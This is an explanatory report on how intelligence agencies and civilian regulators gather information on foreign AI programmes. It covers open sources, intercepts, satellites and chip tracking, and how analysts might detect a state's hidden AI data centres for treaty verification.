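# How intelligence agencies monitor foreign AI programmes, and where their priorities clash with those of civilian regulators

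## What intelligence agencies and civilian AI regulators each do

Intelligence agencies are state bodies that collect and analyse information, much of it secretly, for government decision-makers. They now study foreign work on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) alongside older subjects such as missile programmes and terrorism. In *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, Ewbank, who was a deputy director of the Central Intelligence Agency until early 2024, counts the study of adversaries' AI capabilities among the tasks that US agencies must now take on.

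Civilian regulators, in the broad sense, are public bodies outside the military and intelligence services that test AI models, set standards for them or enforce rules on them. Few have the power to do all three. They need much of the same knowledge as intelligence agencies, but their staff mostly work from evidence that others can check. They also usually publish what they find, which an intelligence officer could go to prison for doing.

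Nine bodies do much of this work in the United States, Britain, the European Union and China:

- The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects US government systems. According to the NSA's *Mission & Combat Support*, it belongs to the Department of War.
- The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) recruits human sources abroad, writes analysis for the president and carries out covert action at the president's direction.
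- The Director of National Intelligence (DNI) oversees the 18 organisations that make up the US intelligence community.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the US Commerce Department, tests AI models under voluntary agreements with their developers. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In autumn 2026 it took the name that heads its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, but the older abbreviation serves for both.
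- Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) is Britain's counterpart to the NSA.
- Britain's AI Security Institute is a government research organisation that tests leading models before and after their release.
- The EU AI Office, inside the European Commission, supervises the makers of general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act.
- The Ministry of State Security is China's main civilian intelligence service, and also hunts foreign spies at home.
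- The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates the country's internet, including the AI services that companies offer to the public.

### From a question to an answer

Official accounts describe intelligence work as a cycle. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *How the IC Works* lists six steps, and the CIA's *The intelligence cycle* lists five because it leaves out evaluation. If processing counts as part of collection, the cycle runs from a policymaker's question through collection, analysis and dissemination to feedback.

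The question comes from the people who will use the answer. In the United States these are the president, the president's advisers, the National Security Council and the large departments. A national security adviser might ask whether a particular Chinese company will be able, within a year, to train a model that can break into the control systems of a power grid. Agency staff first review what earlier work has found, then list what is missing, such as how many chips the company has or what its unreleased models can do.

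Collection means gathering information to fill those gaps. Officers can photograph a data centre by satellite, intercept messages, recruit an engineer, measure a site's physical traces, or read the company's research papers. Other staff translate, decode and sort the material. US agencies call it raw intelligence at this stage because nobody has yet examined it thoroughly. A raw report may be true, out of date or planted to mislead.

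Analysts turn raw reports into finished intelligence, usually an assessment, which is a written judgement about something the agency cannot fully observe. It states a likelihood ("the company can probably do this by next summer") and a level of confidence, which reflects how strong the evidence is. An analyst may think an event likely but have low confidence because the judgement relies on one informant.

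Dissemination means delivering the finished report to the people entitled to read it. The best-known American example is the President's Daily Brief. Those readers give feedback when they ask for more or tell the agency that a report was late or irrelevant. In practice these steps overlap, because analysts who spot a gap send collectors out again before the report is finished. Agencies deliberately keep the readership small. It consists of policymakers, commanders and other senior officials, and a civilian tester gets a copy only if somebody decides to send one.

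### Classification and need-to-know

Classified information is information that an authorised official has ruled too harmful to release. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets three levels for American officials to use. "Confidential" covers material whose disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, "Secret" covers serious damage, and "Top Secret" covers exceptionally grave damage. The official must be able to identify or describe that damage. The material must also fall into a listed category. Information about a foreign AI programme can fall into several, including intelligence sources and methods, information from foreign governments, and scientific or technological matters relating to national security.

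Officials may classify a collection of public facts if the combination reveals something that the separate facts do not. For example, they could classify an analyst's report that combines published chip sales, building permits and job advertisements.

The same order limits what officials can classify and for how long. They may not classify information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or embarrassment, and they must leave material unclassified if they have significant doubt about the need for secrecy. If the official cannot name an earlier date for declassification, the usual term is ten years, with extensions up to 25 and longer protection for the identity of human sources. AI changes a great deal in ten years. A document classified in December 2016 for the usual term would be declassified now, and it would predate the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

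A person may read a classified report only if they have been officially found eligible, have signed a nondisclosure agreement and have a "need-to-know", meaning that someone in the executive branch has decided they require that specific information for an authorised government task. A Top Secret clearance alone therefore gives a CAISI evaluator no general right to browse what the CIA holds on a Chinese laboratory. Agencies can normally share classified reports with one another if the recipients meet these three conditions. But the agency that wrote a report can mark it to prohibit forwarding without permission, and has good reason to do so when the contents would point to the person who supplied them.

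### What makes up an AI programme

Intelligence agencies and civilian regulators both examine frontier AI models, which are those at or near the highest capability of their time. A frontier model is produced by a training run, a very large calculation that adjusts billions or trillions of numbers until the model performs well. Six things go into or come out of a programme that builds such models.

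Chips do the arithmetic, and their combined processing power is called compute. They sit in data centres that need as much electricity as a town or a city. The data from which the model learns are text, computer code, images and records of tasks. Researchers decide what to try, and the methods they arrive at are called algorithms, some of which are short enough to explain in one conversation. The trained weights are the numbers adjusted during training, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model without repeating the training.

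Some of these parts are much easier to move than others. A large data centre cannot be moved, but a model with a trillion weights, stored at one or two bytes each, takes up one or two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. An outsider may therefore have a fair idea of a laboratory's buildings but almost no idea what its newest model can do.

Most of these parts belong to companies. *Intelligence Innovation* (Usher, Kurata and colleagues, 2024), a report from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US non-profit, describes a world in which industry and private institutions have the technological advantage over governments. Much of this advantage comes from money. A data centre that trains a model can also serve paying customers, whereas a plant that makes nuclear warheads can sell only to the state. Companies can also offer scarce researchers salaries that few ministries could match. Armed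 forces run their own AI projects, but they often adapt models that companies have built.

Civilians can usually examine part of a foreign AI programme without any spying. DeepSeek and Z.ai, both Chinese companies, release open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download and run. CAISI has tested models from both, and NIST lists the evaluations publicly. To examine what a company has not released, civilian testers depend on the company's cooperation or on secret information obtained by others.

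### Two mandates side by side

| | Intelligence agency | Civilian regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it serves | The head of government, ministers, military commanders | The public, through ministers and legislators; also companies and users who rely on its tests |
| What counts as evidence | Anything that shifts the odds, including one person's word | Test results and documents that others can check |
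| Who may see the results | Cleared readers with a need-to-know | Usually anyone, minus trade secrets and dangerous details |
| How it answers for its work | Closed sessions with legislators, inspectors general, special courts | Published methods, public comment, open hearings; courts, if it has binding powers |
| What failure looks like | A surprise, a false alarm that led to action, an exposed source | Reassurance about a harmful model, a needless restriction, a result nobody can reproduce |

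The accountability row concerns who can scrutinise each body more than how much scrutiny it gets. US intelligence agencies answer to a Senate committee of 15 members, a House committee, their own inspectors general and a surveillance court of eleven judges, among others. Most of these overseers work out of public view. NIST, by contrast, is taking comments from anyone until February 2027 on CAISI's draft guidance for measuring "uplift", the extra help an AI system gives to a person attempting something.

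Intelligence failures can also reshape institutions. Usher and colleagues put them first among the four things that have historically changed US agencies, and trace the post of Director of National Intelligence, created in 2004, to major intelligence failures.

Civilian bodies can make a warning public very quickly, whereas an intelligence assessment with the same message might stay secret for a decade. On 29 November 2026 the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, about companies that use AI to build their next models. Burnham read passages aloud to a parliamentary committee the next day (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*), and his office published the letter that afternoon. Within hours, The Straits Times reported in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) that the Institute sees "significant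 limitations" in current safety methods.

The table simplifies, and its right-hand column fits the Cyberspace Administration of China badly because that body is also an office of the Communist Party. Civilian bodies are not necessarily independent, either. CAISI acts partly as an advocate, since its official tasks include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reported that in October 2026 the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. In July the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* assigned the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of the British state.

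Intelligence agencies and civilian AI bodies also share people and work. Adam Beaumont, an interim director of the AI Security Institute, had been GCHQ's chief AI officer. NSA experts sit on a CAISI-led taskforce that tests AI models for national security risks, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 added a classified benchmark for models' cyber abilities, alongside a voluntary framework for developers, according to a summary by the House Republican Policy Committee (2026).

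### An invented case

Suppose an engineer at a foreign AI company tells an intelligence officer that the company has finished a model it does not plan to release. The engineer says the model broke into well-defended corporate networks without human help in internal trials. The engineer has been right before about budgets and hiring, but has never reported on what a model can do. No intercept or document supports the account. That same week, a civilian tester in the officer's own country is about to publish an evaluation of the company's newest public model. The model trails the best domestic ones by some months, and the tester describes the added risk as modest in the summary.

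The AI Security Institute found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Tests on released models cannot reveal what either company keeps to itself.

The agency's officers would want to share the engineer's report with only a few people, tell the head of government that it is unconfirmed, and look for a second source. Perhaps twenty people know that the model exists. If the tester cancelled its publication, the company's security staff might ask which of them had talked, and the engineer could be imprisoned or killed. The engineer may also be mistaken, boasting, or working for the other side. The agency may well think it safest to tell the tester nothing and let it publish on schedule.

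The tester's staff would want to know about the secret report before they publish, so that they could delay or rewrite their summary. Banks, hospitals and software maintainers may take a mild summary as a reason to put off expensive defences. But the staff could not cite the secret report, test its claims or explain the delay. If a tester changes its conclusions on grounds nobody is allowed to examine, people lose their main reason to trust its work.

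Suppose analysts put the chance that a rival has such a tool at 30%. A head of government should certainly be told. A public evaluation couldn't treat the same estimate as a finding, because readers can't check the evidence behind it. The agency and the regulator would each be applying their own standard correctly, but the public could still be falsely reassured.

American classification rules would let officials share the report with the head of the testing body, but would not require them to. He or she would need a clearance, and officials would have to accept the need-to-know. In an emergency, agencies may also disclose secrets to people without clearance, but that exception is for imminent threats to life and the defence of the homeland, and disclosing a single unconfirmed account of a capability would be hard to justify under it.

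Without using any secret information, the tester can state in every evaluation that the results cover only the released version and have no bearing on models the company has kept back. This would not warn the banks of anything specific, but it might stop them from reading too much into the summary. The statement has to be routine, because if it first appeared in the week after an engineer had talked, it might give something away.

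## How agencies gather information on a foreign AI programme

US intelligence collectors work from a ranked list of subjects, the National Intelligence Priorities Framework, which turns the president's general priorities into requests for particular kinds of information. The rankings are secret, but since October 2024 the White House has asked the agencies in three published documents to look at foreign AI, and the scope has widened each time.

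### What the White House has asked for

Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gave his national security staff and the DNI's office 90 days to review the list of intelligence priorities. They were to recommend changes that would help agencies notice foreign intelligence threats to American AI companies and related industries such as chip design. Biden was mainly concerned here with theft, and the public text does not instruct agencies to find out what foreign laboratories could build. Bloomberg Government's *White House Tasks US Intel Agencies With Hunting Down AI Theft* (2024) reported that he had made rivals' operations against US AI a top intelligence priority, although the public text orders only a review. A classified annex dealt with countering adversaries' use of AI.

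*America's AI Action Plan*, which the Trump administration released in July 2025, recommends that the intelligence agencies "prioritize, collect, and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects" that may matter for national security. They would do this with the Department of Energy, CAISI, the National Security Council and the White House science office. The plan also recommends regular comparisons of how far American and rival security services have adopted AI. Its recommendations are not binding, but they give CAISI, a civilian testing body, a named role in intelligence work.

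The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump issued in June to replace Biden's memorandum, requires the Director of National Intelligence to prioritise foreign AI across the whole "technology stack", from chips, servers and cloud services to data, models and finished applications. It also covers foreign uses of AI, and foreign AI governance and policies that threaten US security or competitiveness. Read literally, this last provision could make a foreign regulator a subject of collection, for instance if US officials decided that an EU rule threatened American competitiveness.

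The State Department must plan how to share the findings with allies. The public text doesn't mention CAISI or the Commerce Department, so the 2025 recommendation is still the only published basis for CAISI's part in this work. The task has no deadline, although Trump gave officials 90 or 120 days for many of the others.

### Papers, patents, job advertisements and tenders

Open-source intelligence draws on anything the public can read or buy. Research papers are usually the richest source on an AI programme. They name the researchers and their employers, explain methods, and sometimes list the chips used in the experiments. A paper can appear within weeks of the work, or not at all if the company thinks the method is worth keeping secret.

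Patent applications usually become public 18 months after filing, by which time an AI method may be out of date. Job advertisements are more current. If a laboratory suddenly advertises for twenty engineers who know a particular Huawei chip, it is probably moving its training onto that chip. Procurement notices can give quantities, prices and delivery dates for computing equipment, but they mostly cover state bodies, and private companies can buy chips without telling the public.

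Open-source intelligence relies on material that somebody was willing to publish. In *The Case for Creating an Open-Source Intelligence Agency*, Usher (2024) warns that rival states are closing off their domestic data and trying to pollute American datasets. Usher is a retired CIA executive who now works for the Special Competitive Studies Project.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has published two studies of China that show what can be learned from open sources. In *China's Advanced AI Research*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) set out to find who in China was working towards general AI, which they define as software that can cope with unfamiliar situations in many fields. They used only public information, much of it in Chinese. Because nobody knows which method will succeed, they covered machine learning, research modelled on the brain, and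 devices that connect brains to computers.

They chose organisations based on their professional standing, accomplishments, published research and stated aims, and described the work of about 30. Baidu's entry, for example, includes a language model with 260 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Alibaba's includes a model that the company said in June 2021 had a trillion parameters, and another, from five months later, with ten trillion. Parameter counts are easy to collect but are a poor guide to what a model can do.

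The team put its data into a database and built a prototype "watchboard", a display for analysts to follow Chinese AI and perhaps forecast events. They meant it as a start on a monitoring system for foreign science, which they said the United States lacked. They also admitted that they might have missed an important development in a provincial laboratory or one "hiding in plain sight". A list of institutions also goes out of date quickly. DeepSeek, for example, started in 2023, a year after the study came out. According to a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), some open sources pointed to the company's importance months before it got wide attention in the United States.

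In *Wuhan's AI Development*, Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025) studied a single city using Chinese government notices, institute websites, newspapers, a national funding guide and an online map. They located two neighbouring computing centres and two state-backed research institutes in the same development zone, and named the institutes' leaders. They also traced plans for a "large-scale social simulator", a virtual society of millions of simulated people in which officials could try out policies.

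At a Beijing forum on 29 March 2025, one of the simulator's developers described how it works, and the study was out by May. Open-source work can be quick when someone is already following the relevant sources. But the first plan for a general AI platform in Wuhan had been public since May 2021, and Hannas and colleagues say the project had drawn no attention outside China.

Their numbers need some care. A local industry association counted 995 AI companies in Wuhan in 2023, but such a body has little reason to define "AI company" strictly. Existing computing capacity is harder to inflate, but it is easy to promise more. The city's AI computing centre grew from 100 petaflops in May 2021 to 400 in September 2024 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second). The study also cites a projection of 30,000 petaflops for all of Wuhan in 2025, but the headline of its source, a December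 2024 newspaper article, gives just over 10,000 for the whole province of Hubei. Wuhan alone would have had to reach about three times that within roughly a year.

The study covers institutions, people and official ambitions well. It provides much less evidence on whether any of this works, because its descriptions of the simulator and the city's main AI model come largely from the people who built them.

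Hannas and colleagues also write that neither the United States nor its allies have a reliable way to track Chinese work on AI. This is a premise of the Wuhan study, not a finding. The introduction presents it as a lesson of DeepSeek's rise and supports it with a 2021 report by Hannas and Chang. The researchers could hardly have tested the claim using public documents, which would not reveal a classified tracking system.

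Hannas was once the CIA's senior expert on open-source analysis of China. In 2023 he told a congressional hearing that American efforts to monitor foreign science were "frankly pathetic", The Washington Times (2023) reported. He was talking about open-source monitoring, and he had left the CIA before he helped to found CSET, which opened in 2019. His testimony is good evidence of long neglect, but it doesn't show how much the agencies know about Chinese AI in 2026, particularly from secret sources.

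### Intercepted communications

Intercepted communications can reveal information that a company does not make public. The NSA might pick up an order for chips, a complaint about a failed training run, a ministry's request for a demonstration or a table of internal test scores. An agency that broke into a company's network might even copy a model's weights, and could then test the model directly.

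If an agency already has access to a programme's communications, a message can reach an analyst within hours. Getting that access may take months or years, and a software change can end it suddenly. Strong encryption keeps many messages unreadable, and colleagues in the same room may never write down the most important things.

Intercepts also tend to arrive as fragments. If an engineer writes that "the new run beats the old one", an analyst still has to work out which runs the engineer means, how they were tested and whether the difference matters. This requires someone who knows both the language and the technology, and AI companies are competing to hire the same people.

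### Human sources

A person inside a laboratory can explain why a director cancelled a project, whether the staff believe their own test scores, and what the company plans to hold back. Satellite images cannot show what executives intend, and executives may never write it down.

Gathering information from human sources is usually slow. An officer can spend a year winning one engineer's trust, and by then the company may have replaced the model the officer wanted to ask about. Meetings may be rare because each one endangers the source. An engineer who works on training data may know nothing about the company's cyber tests, and may pass on office gossip, believing it to be true. Sources also lose access when they change jobs.

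Agencies can learn some things about people without recruiting a source. The two leaders of one Wuhan institute, Wu Zhiqiang and Zhu Songchun, had been professors at Wright State University in Ohio and at the University of California, Los Angeles, and both had received US defence research grants. Former colleagues could describe their earlier work without betraying anybody, although those memories may be of little use in working out what the two are building now.

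### Satellite imagery

Satellites are best at finding buildings and tracking their construction. Commercial and government satellites can photograph a site repeatedly, so analysts can often see a large data centre a year or more before anyone trains a model there. Cooling equipment and power lines give clues to a building's purpose and size.

Overhead imagery can't identify the chips inside a building, the company renting them or the model they are training. It can also miss upgrades, because an owner can install better hardware without enlarging the building. The AI computing centre in Wuhan quadrupled its capacity in a little over three years, and much of that could have happened indoors. Imagery reveals even less about algorithms, since a better training method produces no change visible from above.

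### Customs and financial records

Chips for training AI are expensive, and only a few companies make the most advanced ones. Sales therefore leave a trail of export declarations, invoices, bank transfers and company registrations. Analysts can use these records to estimate how much compute a programme has bought, usually weeks or months after delivery.

The estimate will be too low if the buyers smuggle chips. Peter Wildeford of IAPS, citing the Financial Times, wrote that smugglers had taken more than $1 billion of AI chips into China while officials in Washington were drafting the Action Plan. Customs records also omit chips that a country makes itself and computing power that its companies rent abroad.

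In the same plan, the White House recommended that Commerce work with intelligence officials to find places where buyers were diverting chips. It also suggested exploring chips that can verify their own location, which could cut the delay for those chips from months to minutes. Commerce, a civilian department, already does similar work when it licenses exports and sends officers abroad to check on them.

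Investment records can help analysts guess where a foreign programme is weak, for example when investors from one country keep approaching companies with the same speciality. In 2024 President Biden told the US committee that reviews foreign investments to consider whether a deal would give a foreign party access to training methods, algorithmic improvements or other AI secrets.

### What AI companies see on their own systems

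An AI company keeps records of who uses its models and what they ask. It may notice thousands of accounts sending similar questions, which can be a sign of distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's outputs. The questions can show which skills a rival is trying to copy. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an industrial scale. AI companies may also be the first to notice hackers looking for their models' weights.

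This information can be very recent because a security team may spot a suspicious pattern the same day. But the team sees only the rival's contact with its own service, not the training that follows, and resellers or false accounts can hide who is using the service. The maker of an open-weight model sees even less, because people can run the model on their own machines.

In NSPM-11 the White House gave officials 120 days, or until early October 2026, to form voluntary security partnerships with AI companies. These may include shared threat intelligence, joint exercises and help with vetting staff. A company that accuses a foreign competitor stands to gain from restrictions on it, so analysts need to see the records behind the accusation.

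CAISI could in principle use its own agreements with developers to request some of the same records, without waiting for an intelligence agency to share them.

### Secret collection or an open-source agency?

American open-source work has never had a settled home. It goes back to a service founded in 1941, largely to translate the foreign press, and the unit that does most of it has moved repeatedly between the CIA and the DNI's office, according to CSIS's *The IC's New OSINT Strategy Gets the Basics Right*, from a Washington think tank. A 2024 strategy promised to make open sources "the INT of first resort", as Federal News Network's *Inside the IC's new open source intelligence strategy* reported. ("INT" is the agencies' shorthand for a type of intelligence.)

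Favere (2024), in *Debating Open Source*, sorts the proposals for reform into three camps: outsourcing the work to private companies, strengthening the existing units, and creating a new agency. Favere spent 15 years in the CIA's open-source unit and its predecessor.

Supporters of outsourcing argue that companies adapt faster than agencies do. Jeffrey Stoff, a former CIA officer whom Favere cites, adds that legal limits on collecting data about Americans put much commercially available data out of intelligence agencies' reach. He proposes that the government fund a consortium to do the research instead.

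Usher wants a new agency inside the intelligence community to buy data, check it and pass it on to the other agencies, which would continue to write the assessments, at least at first. He says existing agencies often pay several times for the same data and have a poor understanding of what they already hold. The new agency's staff would spend much of their time in unclassified offices, where they could talk to companies. Secret collectors could then concentrate on the targets that only they can reach.

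Gauthier (2025), a former senior official at the agency that analyses satellite imagery for the US government, proposes a new agency for open-source intelligence in *A Standalone OSINT Agency for Stronger National Security*. It would sit outside the intelligence community, and its staff would have no security clearances, so that they would not be tempted to classify their work. Gauthier thinks officers who work with secrets may dismiss open evidence that contradicts those secrets. He would start the agency with $25 million and 25 staff from existing offices, and give it a seat on the National Security Council. The Cipher Brief's *Establishing an Independent Open Source Agency Without Security Clearances* makes a similar case and cites a Georgetown estimate that China has 100,000 open-source analysts studying foreign science and technology.

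Opponents doubt that a new agency would fix much. One participant in a CIA journal's roundtable, *Debating How the IC Should Approach Open Source Intelligence* (2024), expected it to get no more money or authority than existing units. Leaving the work spread across agencies also lets each one fit it to its own needs, from supporting troops to briefing the president. Favere points out that few of the prominent reformers have worked as open-source officers. She thinks they neglect practical questions, such as whether the work should centre on data analysis or on knowledge of languages and cultures.

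The argument for secret collection is that open sources are incomplete. Even Gauthier accepts that they can never replace the expensive methods that only governments use. Usher adds that, in his experience, senior officials rarely ask for unclassified assessments and want the best analysis, whatever its sources. This is a serious objection to relying on open sources for AI, because the most dangerous model may be one that its makers have told nobody about.

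But agencies have many other questions about foreign AI, and public sources can at least partly answer most of them. People who read Chinese and understand machine learning can research who runs an institute, what it has published, where it is building and what its released models can do. It makes little sense to risk an agent's life for information that a provincial government has put on its website. An open-source intelligence body could therefore do most of the work by volume, while secret collectors look for unreleased models and private intentions.

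Such a body would also be more useful to civilian regulators. CAISI could quote and check its reports, and publish any disagreements, without needing clearance. Gauthier's version would work best for this, but foreign officials would learn from its publications which pages American analysts found useful, and could take them down. The agencies would still need to do some open-source work privately.

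Both sides argue mostly from officers' experience. A fair test would compare the information that open and secret sources provided about the same laboratory, and only people with access to the secret information could run it. In NSPM-11, Trump gave the job to the Director of National Intelligence and created no new body for open sources.

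## Finding an AI project that a state is hiding

Agencies have many ways to follow an AI company that publishes papers, hires openly and sells a product. If a state orders the same people to work in secret, analysts must look for what a large project needs. Someone has to buy the chips and build or convert a site, people who know how to train models have to work there, and the site uses a great deal of electricity, which ends up as heat.

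Most public research on these traces comes from people who study how countries could verify a treaty limiting AI. They assume that a state is trying to cheat, so their problem is close to the one an intelligence agency faces when there is no treaty.

### How much power 100,000 chips need

Researchers often measure compute in "H100-equivalents", after a chip that Nvidia began selling in 2022. One H100 draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw 70 megawatts (MW). The other server parts and the network switches use about as much again. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) estimates a total of about 150 MW, or up to 200 MW with newer, denser chips.

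An average American home draws an average of about 1.2 kilowatts over the year, so a 150 MW cluster needs as much electricity as 125,000 homes, about the number in a city of 300,000 people. Aluminium smelting takes roughly 14 megawatt-hours per tonne, so the same supply could produce about 90,000 tonnes a year, a small output for a smelter.

Power lines make large industrial sites easy to find. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that even public satellite images show the lines to smelters and desalination plants. It adds that probably no large data centre now gets its electricity through buried lines.

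But each unit of compute needs less power as chips improve. *Google Omaha*, Epoch AI's profile of a data centre in Nebraska, estimates that the computing equipment uses 237 MW and has the computing power of 199,000 H100s, or about 1.2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Epoch expects the site to have 904,000 H100-equivalents using 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028, or about 0.44 kilowatts each. At those rates, the power needed for 100,000 H100-equivalents would fall from about 120 MW to 44 MW in two years, not counting cooling.

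A fixed amount of compute will therefore become easier to hide over time, but a state that wants to match the leaders may not find hiding any easier, because the leaders keep buying more compute. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* puts a leading American training run at about 100,000 chips and projects that a single frontier model will need millions of chips by 2030 if the trend continues.

### What analysts can see from outside

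Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, consider infrared imaging particularly promising for finding concealed data centres. Epoch AI identifies AI data centres in ordinary satellite photographs by their cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations, then uses earlier images to work out when builders cleared the land and put on the roofs.

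In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) asked how small a data centre can get before such methods stop working. They took their data centre counts from a 2023 study by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim.

| Compute, in H100-equivalents | Power | Visible equipment | Comparable sites worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are unusual on a building of 2,000 square metres | 335 to 1,325 data centres above this power |
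| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres above this power |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive, since it all fits in a 12-metre container | 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above this power, and millions of other businesses with similar demand |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellite surveillance is reliable for data centres above 10 MW. This figure rests on one open-source project, Joshua Clymer's software for recognising data centres in satellite images. It found every data centre above 10 MW in his sample and missed all the smaller ones, but there were only four of those. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better than open-source researchers.

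Their estimate also assumes that nobody is hiding the building. They say that if somebody is, analysts can't fully rule out a secret site with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a site with 100,000 would be difficult to conceal.

An agency can also check electricity records. It could steal data from a foreign grid, or measure the grid's activity with its own devices, and use the total to estimate how much computing a site does. Wasil and colleagues warn that such estimates may catch only large violations. As a precedent, they cite economists who compared China's electricity use with its reported growth and suspected that the growth was exaggerated. Scher and colleagues say electricity data are generally less sensitive than other intelligence, and so easier to share. The data would suit a civilian regulator better than most secret material, because its staff could discuss them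 with engineers who have no clearance.

In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI's researchers say that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not reveal who uses it or how much they use it. A state that ran a secret project inside an ordinary commercial data centre would not need a suspicious building.

### An extreme case under the sea

Teague and colleagues examined whether a state could hide a 100,000-chip cluster on the seabed in 75 to 100 steel pods. The plan is unlikely, but it is a useful test of the sensors because each one fails for a different reason.

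Optical and radar satellites can't detect a pod at 30 metres' depth. Thermal satellites would probably miss the running cluster too, because water would disperse the heat on its way up, and the usual thermal satellites have a resolution of around 100 metres and cannot see through cloud. Transformers in the pods would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, but ships, wind farms and pumping stations make the same hum. A listening buoy would also probably have to be within 5 to 20 kilometres to pick up the sound. That usually means placing it inside the other country's territorial waters, which extend about 22 kilometres from the coast.

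Analysts would have a much better chance of finding the site while the state was building it. About 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the power cables that a data centre needs. These ships carry tracking transponders, and analysts can use radar images to find ships whose crews have switched their transponders off.

Repairs might also reveal the site. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. If failures increase in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 would stop about every half hour. Technicians fix many of these faults by hand, for example by unplugging and reconnecting a part. The operator would need a lot of spare equipment or frequent visits by boat.

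According to the paper, a state would find it much easier to use an underground site or an ordinary industrial building, but it still recommends that intelligence agencies follow the technology. Its result probably applies on land too, where diggers, transformers and lorries have to arrive before anyone can train a model. An agency has its best chance of finding a site before it opens.

### Counting chips and watching people

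Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. Few companies make the most advanced chips, so monitors could in principle count them at the factory and follow them to their owners. This works best for chips that are still unsold. To locate chips that a state already owns, Scher and Thiergart rely on declarations and on inspectors whom the state allows in.

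An outside analyst has to reconstruct the chip count from sales. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of the rest, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

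The limit is weaker than it looks, because a government might borrow chips from a company whose holdings are well known, and then no chips would be missing from the count. Knowing who owns chips also doesn't reveal where they are, and Epoch's catalogue of large data centres covers sites with only 15% of the 20.2 million chips.

Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's compute.

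Trade and procurement records show only a little of this. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found Chinese universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million. It also found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. At the same price per chip, those shipments would contain about 440 chips, bringing the total to roughly 500, less than a thousandth of Epoch's middle estimate. C4ADS was tracing routes, not trying to count every chip, but an analyst who relied only on such records would miss nearly all of them.

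Even China's total computing power is in dispute. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls the question unanswered and approaches it in two ways. One article counts the chips that Chinese buyers could have obtained, and its companion estimates the total from the computing power that the country's AI models need.

Researchers' behaviour can reveal a project that has left few physical traces. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that leading American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. An analyst could look for the same pattern among AI researchers, along with sudden moves to a remote city or an unknown employer. A halt in publishing is a weaker clue now because AI companies routinely stop their staff from publishing. Only two of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared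 include monitoring where researchers work.

Insiders may also come forward. Wasil and colleagues suggest paying them, and point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. They concede that a determined state could cut its employees off from anyone they might tell.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how nuclear inspectors identify suspect sites partly through tips from national intelligence agencies. The early inspection system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. The stronger system that followed has had no known major failures, though some may have gone undiscovered.

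### How large a hidden project could be

The most detailed public estimate comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In its scenario *AI 2040*, the United States and China agree to monitor each other's chips and delay superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost everything) until 2040. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction.

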